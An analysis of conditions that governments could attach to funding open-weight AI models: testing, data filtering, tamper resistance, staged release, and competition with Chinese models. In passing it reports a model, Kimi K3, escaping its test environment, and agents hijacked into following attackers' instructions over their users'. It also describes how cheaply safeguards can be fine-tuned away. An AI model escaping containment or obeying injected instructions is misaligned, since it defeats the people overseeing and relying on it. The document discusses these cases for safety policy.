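European governments face the same choice over projects such as OpenEuroLLM and Switzerland's Apertus. A modest public model is unlikely to add much danger, but its funding terms may set a precedent. If a later grant pays for a model near the frontier, officials will find it easier to extend an existing testing requirement than to introduce one when the model is nearly finished.

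### Three sets of conditions

The Manhattan Institute's proposal comes closest to a bargain. It would offer antitrust protection in exchange for open releases that are scheduled and independently tested. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* credits the proposal to the scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

Companies seem to want this protection. Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for company lawyers to let their researchers contact rivals directly about security, and that the barrier may be even higher for small start-ups. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal protections, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partly cover agreements between AI companies to slow development. The protection would cost the Treasury almost nothing, but legislators would have to limit it to security work because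 companies could harm the public by using their meetings to divide up customers or keep prices high.

The schedule is meant to fix a weakness of voluntary releases. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers often choose Chinese models because American companies make one-off releases they can't plan around. Leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

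A company that would rather keep its models closed might welcome a failed test, because it would then not have to publish. If it also kept its antitrust protection, it would have a strong incentive to submit its most dangerous model. Legislators could end the protection if no model had passed by a certain date, but that would add to the pressure on evaluators to pass something. It would be better to let the company substitute an older or weaker model that does pass, which would keep the schedule without lowering the standard.

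*Beyond the Binary* and the framework by Tse and colleagues propose conditions for release but do not tie public funding to them. A funder could include either set of conditions in a grant agreement.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want the degree of openness to depend on how much safety a developer can demonstrate. They expect most models to remain fully open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could work with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. If no form of access is safe enough, the model would stay unpublished. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

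This scheme places the burden of proof on the developer, so its effect depends on how much proof it demands. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who testified to the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Officials could ask for what the UK's AI Security Institute calls a safety case, rather than certainty. In a safety case, the developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument. For a funded model, one claim might be that a well-equipped attacker with a set budget could not raise the model's biology scores above a certain level. Evaluators can test such a claim, although an attacker with a larger budget might still raise the scores further.

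If vetted researchers can download a leading model, a single leaked copy would turn limited access into a full release. The comparison with medical data tends to hide this risk, because most people have no use for a stranger's medical records, but many would want a leading model. Giving researchers access only in a controlled environment avoids this, but it takes away the independence that makes the weights valuable to them.

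Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model in full if its risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. They stage or restrict access to a yellow model, and suspend the release of a red one until it has been evaluated again. To place a model in a zone, testers simulate attackers who modify it and compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. They repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the training methods or the form of release.

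| Proposal | What testers examine | Who judges | What follows a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Institute | The risks of each scheduled release | Independent evaluators | The company does not publish that model |
| Özcan and colleagues | Whether the developer has shown that release is safe | Developers, using standards from safety institutes | Access for vetted researchers only, or no release |
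| Tse and colleagues | What a modified copy could do, and what it adds to existing tools | Developers, with outside audits of the strongest models | Staged or restricted access, or suspension |

A public funder would need to tighten the framework by Tse and colleagues in several places. They want the most intensive testing and outside audits for models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. Since open models trail closed ones by several months, few would ever require an audit, however dangerous they became. The American framework has the same problem because it uses the term "state-of-the-art". A funder could avoid this by tying audits to fixed levels of dangerous capability.

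The zones also depend on an overall judgement that includes how well society can withstand misuse. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But a developer cannot publish weights only in well-prepared countries. A Swiss funder might reasonably find a model safe for Swiss hospitals, though criminals could use the same file against hospitals in a country with almost no computer security. A grant would therefore have to specify which countries' defences to consider when judging whether a model is safe to release.

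Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control. That is defensible if the question is only what openness adds, but a funder has a wider interest because the model might not exist without its money. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cybersecurity researchers found that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A funder would want to know about such behaviour even if the weights were going to stay private.

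### Whether developers can meet the conditions

A safety condition is useful only if developers can meet it and evaluators can check that they have. Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical safeguards for open weights and found that most are immature, though filtering the training data has made real progress.

Filtering removes material before training, so the model has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. Experiments suggest that filtering is most durable when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, but Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data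 did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Nobody yet knows how well filtering scales. Larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses, and it is unclear whether they can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. Developers may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when they would have to start again. A funder that requires filtering should therefore set aside money to test it on small models first.

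Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Researchers measure resistance in steps, which are small adjustments to the weights during further training. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand malicious training on thousands of examples or more. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the most resistant ones withstand only several hundred steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might run even thousands of steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so nobody could meet the terms of a grant that required "tamper-proof" weights.

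Few developers report using such safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for the most popular 2025 model from each of the ten organizations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Tests of the model after malicious modification | 1 (gpt-oss) |
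| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, and practice has changed a little since the researchers collected the download figures in October 2025. For example, Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was among the ten models, released GLM-5.3 in stages the following summer. Still, a funder that only required developers to report publicly on these five safeguards would have learned more than most of them chose to publish.

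Staged release is easier to require because it depends less on new technology. Casper and colleagues point out that offering a fine-tuning interface before publishing the weights can be useful, because the developer can see what people try to turn the model into while there is still time to change the release plan. The stages should end on fixed dates unless testers find a problem. Otherwise, a company could collect public support for an open model and never publish it.

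More technical forms of staging are much further from use. A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, but the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't know how hard it would be to reconstruct the hidden part. A developer can also encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but the largest open models have trillions.

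After release, a funder can still influence the developer, but it can't control copies of the model that others have downloaded. It can withhold part of the money and pay it out as the developer fixes faults, publishes new versions and looks for dangerous variants on hosting sites. Watermarks that identify a model would help the developer find these variants, but ordinary modifications can remove current watermarks, so a funder shouldn't rely on them.

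Governments can also pay to develop safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that private developers have limited reason to invest in them because success is uncertain and the benefits go to everyone. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported the July letter in favour of open weights but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia set up three days later to develop shared safety and security tools. More than 30 other companies joined, so the work has support, but signing a letter takes less effort than contributing researchers and code. A public grant for better filtering tools would help every developer, including those who would never accept conditions on a release.

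### How wide the safe range is

The Manhattan Institute's scholars concede that a funded model has only a narrow range of capability in which it can compete with Chinese models and still be safe enough to publish. That range may also shrink or disappear as Chinese models improve. For example, if the best Chinese open model scores 80 on a test of general ability and American models become too dangerous to publish at 85, a funded model has to score between 80 and 85. If a new Chinese model scores 88 six months later, no American model can be both competitive and safe enough to publish.

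Filtering could widen the range by separating general ability from dangerous skill. A model that scores 90 but has learned almost no dangerous biology may be safer than an unfiltered model that scores 82. The evidence so far makes this separation fairly plausible for biology but much less plausible for computer security, where harmful and useful skills are closely tied. A funder could therefore set a strict limit in biology with little effect on most users, but a similar limit on hacking skill would make the model worse at security work that many of them need.

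### Whether conditions send users abroad

Opponents of safety conditions argue that users will choose foreign models without them. According to *Cui Bono*, the signatories of the July letter made a similar argument that restrictions would push development offshore. Brookings argues that people adopt the best model available, whatever country it comes from. The foreign alternatives are good. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* cites an Atlantic Council report that ranked Kimi K3 fourth among all models worldwide on one index in July 2026. R Street Institute puts the earlier GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost.

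The objection applies much more strongly to a legal restriction than to conditions on support. A company that refuses the conditions can still publish whatever it would have published without the programme, so it will accept them only if the support is worth more to it than the burden of meeting them. The programme can therefore reduce the supply of American open models only when a supported model fails its test, or when testing takes so long that users have switched to other models.

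The argument from user behaviour also applies to some conditions but not others. Users compare price, quality and licences, so they notice a restrictive licence but not a test that the developer ran before release. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models above 20 billion weights carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. It also reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. These figures don't show that licences caused the difference, but they suggest that a funder worried about foreign competition should require developers to test their models and restrict users as little as possible.

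Some safety conditions could attract users. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted this kind of hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness. A bank that wants an agent to handle payments has good reason to care how well it resists hijacking, and a funder could require developers to publish those test results. These figures are old, and newer Chinese models may do better.

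Foreign models can also come with conditions. Z.AI helped write one of the frameworks compared here, and the Chinese government has proposed export controls that may require licences for new open releases. If Chinese developers test their strongest models and release them in stages, American funders give up less by asking the developers they fund to do the same.

The objection is most convincing when a condition removes something users want. Suppose an American funder pays for an open model only if the developer filters out most of its hacking skill. Hospital security teams would have good reason to download GLM-5.3 instead, and criminals would do so anyway. The funder would have paid for a model that was safer than GLM-5.3 but of little use for defence. It could help the hospitals more by paying for their access to a stronger closed model that its developer offers only to vetted defenders,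 and could spend its open-weight money on models for other work.
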